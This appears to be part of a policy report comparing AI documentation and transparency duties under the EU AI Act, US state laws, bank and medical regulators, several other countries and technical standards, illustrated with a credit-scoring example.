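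Under draft procedural rules, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Old versions of a model's documentation could therefore remain important long after the company has withdrawn the model.

In late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already noted complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. It also summarises an open letter from the Future Society and other groups, which calls for the AI Office to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter also argues that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office may have a precise figure for the computation used in a training run, but that figure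 comes from the developer. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

### Three US state laws

Compared with the EU, the United States requires developers to publish more and to keep fewer files for a regulator. The most important laws come from California and New York. As of spring 2026, their terms overlapped only partly with the EU's.

**SB 53**, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above USD 500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days.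 By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a report without the risk assessments.

Two other documents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries address a problem that the EU's definition leaves open, since a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone can buy it. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up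 to USD 1 million per violation from a large developer.

**AB 2013**, also from California, covers far more developers. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California must post documentation of its training data on their website, regardless of company size. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post the documentation before each new release or substantial modification. It must cover twelve items, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, whether these include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary". It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. Systems used solely for security, for flying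 aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

New York's **RAISE Act** resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed changes that brought it closer to the Californian law, including on the revenue threshold. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. The maximum penalty is USD 1 million for a first violation and USD 3 million for later ones.

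All three laws face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order itself can't overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had already shown some reluctance in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

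### The trade-secret objection

Developers object that much of this information is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company may spend millions finding out which mixture of data produces a good model, and a rival could then copy that mixture from a public document for free. Once the information is public, it can no longer be a trade secret. Slaughter and May observe that developers have become more reluctant to disclose their training data as competition has intensified, while rightsholders press for more openness.

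xAI took this objection to court at the end of December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally. The ruling doesn't decide the case, though it suggests that a developer needs to identify the particular secret that a high-level summary would reveal.

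The usual answer to the objection is **tiered disclosure**, in which the most sensitive details go only to a regulator bound by confidentiality and other recipients get as much as they need for their own purposes. While the Code was being drafted, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the AI Office to adopt this approach, and the form's three tick boxes largely follow it. Similarly, under the draft procedural rules that Rijo describes, a company under investigation could see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers, which would help protect other firms' secrets in it.

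SB 53 instead lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the document it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. AB 2013 has no redaction provision, which may be why xAI challenged it.

Tiers work well for details such as exact computing figures, which a regulator can use but the public mostly can't. They work less well for training data, because rightsholders often have the strongest interest in it but are in the lowest tier. Tiers also depend on the regulator requesting information. If the AI Office never asks for a model's technical documentation, it may go unread outside the company. The objection is also weaker for general facts than for recipes. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for disclosure in Wan and colleagues' assessment,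 so extensive openness is commercially possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

The regimes divide the documents among recipients as follows:

| Law | Document | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office; national authorities through it | On request |
| EU AI Act | Information for integration (Annex XII) | Downstream providers | Without a request |
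| EU AI Act | Training-content summary | Public | By release on the EU market |
| EU Code, systemic risk | Safety framework and model report | AI Office; public summary only if needed | Report generally due by release |
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Public, with redactions | By release |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
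| SB 53 | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Usually within 15 days |
| AB 2013 | Training-data documentation | Public | Before release or substantial modification |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public | From 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Incident report | State of New York | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

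## What do sector regulators and other countries expect?

Bank supervisors asked for model documentation long before any legislature passed an AI law, because they worried that a bank could lose money by trusting a faulty model. Medical regulators want evidence that a device is safe, and governments that automate their own decisions owe citizens an explanation. These different purposes lead to different documents with different readers.

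### Banks in the United States

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The guidance covered pricing, trading and credit models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

Under the guidance, which the FDIC (2024) reproduces, a bank should keep a **model inventory**, a list of every model in use, under development or recently retired. The entry for the credit system in the loan example would give its purpose, inputs, outputs and any restrictions on its use. It would also give the names of the people responsible for the system and the dates it was last updated and checked. An examiner can use the inventory to find models that nobody has checked for years.

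The documentation for each model had to be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The EU's Annex IV has no such test of comprehension. A bank could apply the test by giving the file to a new analyst and asking how the model works and where it fails. The agencies recognised that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and advised banks to give developers incentives to do so.

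**Independent validation** means that people who neither built the model nor use it, and have no stake in the result, check whether it works. They examine its design and the evidence for it, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. For the credit system, they would check whether borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5 per cent actually defaulted at about that rate. They would also check how often loan officers override the model, because frequent overrides may mean the officers have noticed a fault. The bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year and reject any whose faults it could not fix.

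A bank that bought its model had to do all this too. It had to ask the supplier for test results, known limitations and evidence of how the supplier had developed the model. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which is changing an input slightly to see how the output changes.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, announcing its successor in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas but asks for much less detail:

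| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Clear to someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Inventory | Suggested list of contents | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Validators | Generally not the model's developers or users | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Review | At least yearly | Depends on the model |

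The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than USD 30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but missing documentation alone is no longer grounds for criticism. Large banks have spent fifteen years building departments around SR 11-7 and will probably keep them, while smaller banks without such a department have less reason to create one.

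The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which was the American document closest to the loan example. Separate laws on credit-refusal notices still require lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). It therefore covers the credit model but not the language model that reads applicants' bank statements. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out for themselves how to manage the excluded systems.

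The OCC has since filled part of this gap. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), introduced a framework for examiners. US agencies have used "super intelligence" as their term for AI since an executive order in the autumn. The framework (OCC, 2026) mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions, and one of its sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". The OCC bases risk on the possible consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal texts.

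According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document a system's purpose, the data it can access, the actions it can take and when a human must intervene. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, but a bank without this documentation may still find examinations difficult, especially as the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine one. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, describes these conversations as mainly fact-finding.

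Smaller banks are more likely to hear from state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

### Banks in the United Kingdom

British supervisors have kept closer to the 2011 approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to UK banks and building societies that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks, including UK branches of foreign banks, may choose to follow it.

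The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs badly. A bank must make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework. It must also assess itself against the principles every year and report the findings to its board. The PRA doesn't routinely collect these assessments but can ask for them, as the Bank of England explains.

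The two countries also define a model differently. The American guidance covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates", while the British definition includes methods with qualitative output, and the British principles apply regardless of technology. A language model that summarises bank statements could therefore belong in a British bank's model inventory. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions, which the American guidance leaves out.

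### Medical devices

A company that wants to sell an AI medical device in the US, such as software that detects tumours in scans, must usually first submit an application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said the company should describe the model, explain where its data came from and how experts labelled it, and show that it kept the test data separate from the training data. The company should also report performance for relevant groups of patients and explain how it will monitor the device after sale. The draft includes a sample model card for the device's users.

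Companies don't have to follow guidance, but they do have to follow the law on marketing devices. If an application leaves out something the reviewers need, they can put it on hold or refuse it. In either case, the company can't lawfully sell the device. The EU AI Act doesn't require this kind of outside review for a credit-scoring system.

Congress created the **predetermined change control plan** in 2022 because software changes after approval. In the plan, a company describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. Inspectors can also compare the plan with the company's records of what it later changed. Since February 2026, revised quality rules have let inspectors see internal audit reports that the old rules kept from them.

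Some software avoids this process because the law does not treat it as a device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so a developer that explains its software well may not have to submit a file to the FDA.

### Decision support in health records

Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, concerns predictive software used by doctors and nurses, such as a tool in a hospital's electronic record system that warns when a patient may be developing sepsis. The supplier of a certified record system must provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools it supplies, which are facts about how a tool works and how its developer built it. The HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) mentions the output, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language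 version from within the software. The deadline for suppliers was 31 December 2024.

The rule's definition of predictive decision support applies regardless of a tool's risk or purpose, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* says language models will probably fall under it too if the supplier of the record system provides them to support decisions. The information should help a hospital judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*.

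Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals need certified systems to avoid lower Medicare payments, so a supplier that loses certification could lose most of its customers.

*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule (HTI-5) from the federal office for health IT, ASTP/ONC, would "fully remove" what the office calls the AI model card requirements. It would also delete 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria to reduce costs for suppliers. The source attributes would be removed on the day the office publishes a final rule, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. The proposal does not itself change the 2024 requirements.

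If these requirements were repealed, the FDA's rules would not replace them, because those rules don't cover every sepsis warning and the FDA's file is mostly confidential. A large hospital could still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small clinic might not have the bargaining power to do so.

### Governments that use AI themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department starts using a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it must complete an **Algorithmic Impact Assessment** and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire with a score. Questions about risk produce a raw impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and this determines one of four levels:

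| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I, little or no impact |
| 26–50% | II, moderate |
| 51–75% | III, high |
| 76–100% | IV, very high |

Higher levels bring more duties. A system at level II needs an outside expert to review it, and at level III a human must make the final decision.

A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, including whether the system keeps an audit trail. If the department gets at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the impact score. For example, a system for deciding disability benefits that scores 54 per cent would drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. This gives departments a good reason to keep records, but it also lets paperwork replace a safeguard, even though the decisions matter just as much to applicants.

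The directive is an internal government policy, so a department that ignores it faces pressure rather than a fine from the Treasury Board, which manages the civil service. The directive also requires departments to keep the right to examine and test software they buy, so that a supplier can't use trade secrecy to block an audit.

The United Kingdom has a simpler scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body fills in a record that explains what a tool does, how it affects decisions and who is responsible for it, first in a short summary and then in more technical detail. The government made this compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found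 only 33 published records as of January 2025. Departments face no penalty for a missing record, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a department has no such tools or has failed to report them.

The US government mostly relies on its power as a buyer. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Before using a "high-impact" system, they must also test it and write an impact assessment. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

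Another OMB memorandum, from December 2025, covers purchases of large language models. It tells agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For some purchases, they should ask for more, such as details of training and evaluations. The memorandum carries out an executive order that requires models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks the resulting contract terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal. For a company with large federal contracts, that risk is probably a stronger incentive than a modest fine.

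### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it sets special duties for a list of sensitive uses, including loan screening and hiring, which it calls "high-impact" AI. A company that offers such a system must manage its risks, protect users and arrange human supervision. As far as technically possible, it must also have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and its training data. It must document these measures and keep the documents for five years, half as long as the EU requires for technical documentation.

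The main reader of these documents is South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which can investigate companies and demand the documents. If a company fails to keep them, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about USD 20,000) only if it disobeys. The ministry has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. For a large bank, the order and the bad publicity are likely to matter more than the fine.

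### China

China requires companies to make a regulatory filing before or soon after they launch public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. Under rules from 2022, the provider of a recommendation algorithm with this ability must submit a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment report to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC publishes part of the filing.

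A generative AI service must also pass a security assessment before launch. The provider sends the provincial office of the CAC a package that includes its assessment report, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. By the end of 2024, 302 generative services had completed this registration.

The tests have numerical pass marks, unlike those in Annex IV. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard, requires the provider to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. The provider must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. Much of what counts as unacceptable is political, such as content that undermines state power.

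Failing to file an algorithm can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly USD 1,400 to 14,000), and the regulator can also have a service suspended. A bank's internal credit model would not need a filing, but a chatbot it offers to the public probably would.

### Common ground and conflicts

| Regime | Who writes | Who reads | Trigger | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Bank, with supplier's evidence | Validators, examiners | Use of a material model | No penalty by itself |
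| UK SS1/23 | Bank | Board; PRA on request | Use of a model by a bank in scope | Supervisory pressure; a named manager answers |
| FDA | Manufacturer | FDA reviewers; summary often public | Application to market a device | Hold or refusal |
| US source attributes | Supplier of record system | Clinicians and hospitals | Supply of a predictive tool | Possible loss of certification |
| Canada | Department | Public | Before use | Internal discipline |
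| UK records | Public body | Public | Use of a tool in scope | No penalty |
| US purchasing | Supplier | Agency | Purchase of a language model | Possible loss of the contract |
| South Korea | Company offering the system | Ministry | High-impact use | Order, then fine |
| China | Service provider | CAC; part is public | Launch of a public service | Fine or suspension |

Most of these regimes call for a record of what a system is for, what data went into it, how well it works and who is responsible, so a company that keeps one good internal file can reuse much of it. Most also call for more when the stakes are higher, but they differ on whose interests count when judging the stakes.

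The American bank guidance defines model risk as the danger of financial harm and measures a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that decides on a few hundred small loans may hardly matter to a large bank, so the bank could reasonably keep only brief records on it. The EU and South Korea, however, list this kind of lending decision as a sensitive use because a refusal matters to the applicant.

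Who has to produce the documentation also varies. In the EU, the software company writes the main file once for all its customers. Under the bank guidance, each bank has to satisfy itself that the model works, so the company may get slightly different requests for evidence from each bank. New York City's hiring-audit law requires the employer to publish the results of a bias audit, even if another company built the tool.

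Publication is harder to reconcile with internal validation, because a single document would probably do both jobs badly. A bank's validation report may describe exactly how an applicant could manipulate the score, and it is useful because its writers can be blunt about the model's faults. Canada and the UK publish records so that citizens can object to a system, which requires plain language and some willingness to admit the system's limits in public.

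The sharpest conflict is over how a language model should handle politics. To register a chatbot in China, a company must show that the chatbot keeps prohibited political content out of its answers. To sell a model to a US agency, a company must show that it hasn't deliberately built partisan judgments into the model. A company doing both could use the same template for both sets of documentation, but it would have to test for different things and might need to supply two versions of the model.

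## What do technical standards add to the legal duties?

A company that sells one credit-scoring system in several of these countries has good reason to look for a common method. Technical standards offer one. Committees of experts write them to turn broad duties, such as keeping adequate documentation, into procedures, lists and tests that engineers can follow. The main texts differ a great deal in what they cover:

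| Text | What it covers | What following it shows | Legal effect under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation has working procedures | None |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information about an AI system | The organisation considered a common list of items | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Practices for managing risk | Only what the organisation can document about its own practice | None |
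| IEEE 7001 | What a system can show each group of people | The system reaches a stated level for that group | None |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | The provider has procedures for complying with the Act | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Nothing yet, because the texts are drafts | None unless the Commission cites them |

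### A certificate for the organisation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The software company would have to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It would also compare its controls with the 38 listed in an annex, which cover subjects such as event logs, technical documentation and the origin of data. It can omit a control if it explains why in a "statement of applicability".

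A certifier reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which Luxembourg's standards body lists in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), sets requirements for the certifiers, including the auditors' competence and the time they should spend. Without such rules, a certifier could send an information security expert who has never examined a machine-learning model.

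None of this tests the credit model. An auditor may ask for the record of the model's last accuracy test and object if there isn't one, but doesn't rerun the test or set a pass mark. A certified company could therefore sell an inaccurate model without breaking its own procedures. The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a bank that receives a certificate should check that the stated scope includes the team that built the credit model.

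### A list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792:2025 is a taxonomy, or structured list, of the information that people may need about an AI system. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025), has the same text. It arranges the items at four levels:

- the context, including labour practices, consumers' needs and environmental effects;
- the system, including its intended purposes, uses to avoid, limitations, logging and performance;
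- the model, including the type of technology, how the developer built it and the data used;
- the dataset, including its origin, biases, preparation and maintenance.

Another part covers what different stakeholders need. A customer such as the bank needs enough information to decide whether the system suits its situation, while an auditor needs to assess whether it meets specified requirements.

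The standard also allows for products that combine several firms' work. The developer of the language model that reads bank statements could document its model once. The software company could then refer to that document in its own, add a description of the credit model, and leave out the developer's advice on uses that never arise in lending.

A company can follow ISO/IEC 12792 without disclosing every item. The standard makes exceptions for proprietary source code, for dataset funders that a contract prevents the company from naming, and for details of data labellers' pay that may intrude on their privacy. A company can also weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. These exceptions are reasonable, but they leave most of the decisions to the company. Two firms could follow the standard and publish very different amounts, so a bank learns little about how complete its supplier's disclosure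 is from the supplier's use of the standard.

### The NIST framework

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and contains 72 outcomes under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes something an organisation should achieve without prescribing a method or a pass mark. NIST words the main ones on documentation, transparency and explanation as follows:

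- **Govern 1.4:** the organisation establishes its risk management "through transparent policies, procedures, and other controls".
- **Map 2.2:** it documents the "AI system's knowledge limits" and how people can use and oversee the output.
- **Measure 2.8:** it examines and documents "risks associated with transparency and accountability".
- **Measure 2.9:** "The AI model is explained, validated, and documented", and people interpret its output in context.

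Map 2.2 comes closest to a test of quality. The documentation must provide "sufficient information to assist relevant AI actors when making decisions", so a long file that nobody can use would fail. This is similar to the test of comprehension in the 2011 guidance for American banks. Measure 2.9 is vaguer because it doesn't specify who should receive the explanation, so the software company could claim to have met it by explaining the model to its own engineers.

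NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The four outcomes above mention none of these, but Map 1.2 refers to demographic diversity and Measure 2.12 to environmental impact.

### Pairing one framework with another

Suppose the software company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an American bank asks how it meets the NIST framework. NIST publishes a crosswalk for this purpose, a table that pairs each of its outcomes with clauses of the ISO standard. Some pairs are close. For monitoring a system in use, the crosswalk points to the clauses on monitoring, operation and event logs. Others lose part of the outcome:

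| NIST outcome | Paired subjects in ISO/IEC 42001 | Missing from the clause headings |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.9: explain, validate and document the model | Data provenance, deployment, technical documentation, information for users | Explanation |
| Measure 3.3: let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes | Information for users, communication of incidents, external reporting | Appeal |
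| Govern 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | Documentation of data, tools, computing resources and staff | A list of the systems |
| Manage 2.4: be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Intended use, responsible design, technical documentation, information for users | Deactivation |

The crosswalk has no column showing how closely the two items in each pair match. A refused applicant's right to appeal and a company's channel for reporting incidents are related subjects, but a company can have the channel without allowing appeals.

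The ISO clause on technical documentation is paired with eleven of the 72 outcomes, including those on human oversight and third-party components. If the company treated every pair as proof, one good technical file would count towards all eleven, and a system with no off switch could still get credit for human oversight.

The crosswalk, which NIST wrote from the final draft of the ISO standard, also has some clerical errors. One row gives a clause on customers the clause number for the AI policy, and Govern 5.2 is listed twice with different clauses beside it. The crosswalk could still save the company days of reading by showing where to look. The company would then have to compare the two texts and supply whatever its certificate doesn't cover.

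### Levels of transparency

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, takes a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021. The standard has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies and auditors, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. It applies to software as well as robots. In the loan example, the bank's loan officers are the users, and their levels might look like this:

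| Level | What the user gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | A score and nothing else |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works and behaves | A guide with sample applicants and their scores |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice version with invented applicants |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | A button that gives the reasons for the last score |
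| 4 | On request, an answer about what the system would do in a given situation | The score the applicant would get with smaller debts |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Reasons beside every score, in more detail for new staff |

A tester can check most of this by using the system, which is harder to do with "transparent policies". Each group also has its own levels, so the credit system could reach level 4 for loan officers and level 0 for the public. The higher level for loan officers would not help a refused applicant.

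The scale has limits even for loan officers. Level 3 requires an explanation, but the wording above gives no way to measure whether the stated reasons determined the score. IEEE also doesn't set a level that every system must reach, though a bank could write "level 3 for users" into its contract and have something definite to test on delivery.

### The first European standard with legal effect

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Each such standard has an Annex ZA, which links its clauses to provisions of the law. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that the annex to EN 18286 links to Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

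Annex ZA resembles the NIST crosswalk in form, but public officials check the match before it takes effect. The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST* allows citation only where a standard "actually satisfies the relevant legal requirements". The Commission notes that the European Parliament and member states can still object to a standard after its citation, and that the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw it.

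The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines "quality" as compliance with the Act. This is narrower than the definition in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also includes meeting customers' expectations. A credit model that rejects every risky applicant might satisfy a bank, but under the draft its quality would be poor if it discriminated unlawfully.

The draft also requires a written strategy for complying with the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency. For each one, the provider can choose:

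- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited;
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself;
- other standards;
- another technical solution, including one of its own.

In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors uses a solution it developed after an in-depth risk assessment. The credit company could similarly design its own logs and still follow the standard. The presumption would cover its procedure for choosing the design, but not the logs.

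The draft defines traceability as the "ability to trace the history of the AI system", from its specification to its retirement. An investigator could use this history to find out who approved a model update and on what evidence, but would still need the log of the individual decision to reconstruct the refusal of a particular applicant.

As with the technical file, nobody outside the credit company has to confirm that it follows EN 18286 for its credit-scoring system, so the first outside check may be an authority's investigation. EN 18286 has legal effect under the Act, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has none, although it involves an outside check.

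### Why the ISO certificate does not count

A standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, and the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001. International origin does not rule a standard out, since the European standards bodies can adopt an ISO text in full. They did so with ISO/IEC 12792, which now carries the European prefix EN but still gives no presumption without a citation.

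According to Smith, the Commission has also had doubts since May 2024 about how well the content of ISO/IEC 42001 fits the Act. One difficulty is the list of controls, because Smith says a harmonised standard may not leave a provider to make arbitrary decisions, such as which controls to select. A legal duty to keep logs would have little effect if a company could exclude logging in its statement of applicability.

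The two standards also define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which in practice usually means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines it by the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred good applicants a year might be a minor risk to the software company and a serious one to the applicants. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the system's effects on individuals.

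A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably still reuse much of its document control, staff training and internal auditing to meet EN 18286, which has an annex comparing the clauses of the two standards. It would need to add a strategy for legal compliance and procedures for duties specific to the Act, such as reporting serious incidents to authorities.

### The standards that do not exist yet

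The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and EN 18286 covers one of them. A draft, prEN 18229, covers the three that matter most here, with logging in part 1, transparency in part 2 and human oversight in part 3. All three parts were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, and none had been published by October.

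According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on transparency will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The requirements matter because a harmonised standard on transparency should set out what a company must tell the bank, while ISO/IEC 12792 lists things for the company to consider.

If the standards are late again, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the Act. These also create a presumption of conformity, but Commission officials would have to settle technical questions that the experts have not yet finished working through. The credit company can't count on having either the standards or the specifications. Until one is available, it could use ISO/IEC 12792 to organise its instructions for use and write its own argument for why those instructions satisfy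 Article 13.

### Who can read and write the standards

The AI Act is free to read, but many of the standards are not. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) prices the 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 at 181 Swiss francs. EN 18286 is also for sale, though IEEE offers IEEE 7001 for free. The cost of a standard is trivial for a bank, but a start-up may need a dozen of them. A refused applicant would also have to pay to find out what a company means when it claims to follow one.

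Critics object to the cost of standards, and they also argue on legal grounds that people shouldn't have to buy the law, especially when a company can use a standard to shift the burden of proof onto the authorities. The EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott case in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to four standards, mostly on toy safety.

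Defenders of the price usually argue that sales pay for the committees and editors who produce the texts. The concern is real, but taxpayers already bear part of the cost. The European Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI Act standards, and an EU-funded programme has paid more than EUR 7 million to over 900 European standards experts in information technology.

A second dispute concerns how the standards are drafted. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and that the public can't see the experts' affiliations or the minutes of their meetings. The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that its officials attend as observers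 and don't draft. It had earlier told the group that it had no documents showing who the experts work for.

The committee also has 17 partner and liaison organisations by Smith's count, including trade unions, equality bodies and the consumer group ANEC. They can comment on drafts, but only national standards bodies can vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements to protect consumers. CEN-CENELEC also promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" in that announcement. This may be optimistic, because the standard governs a company's procedures.

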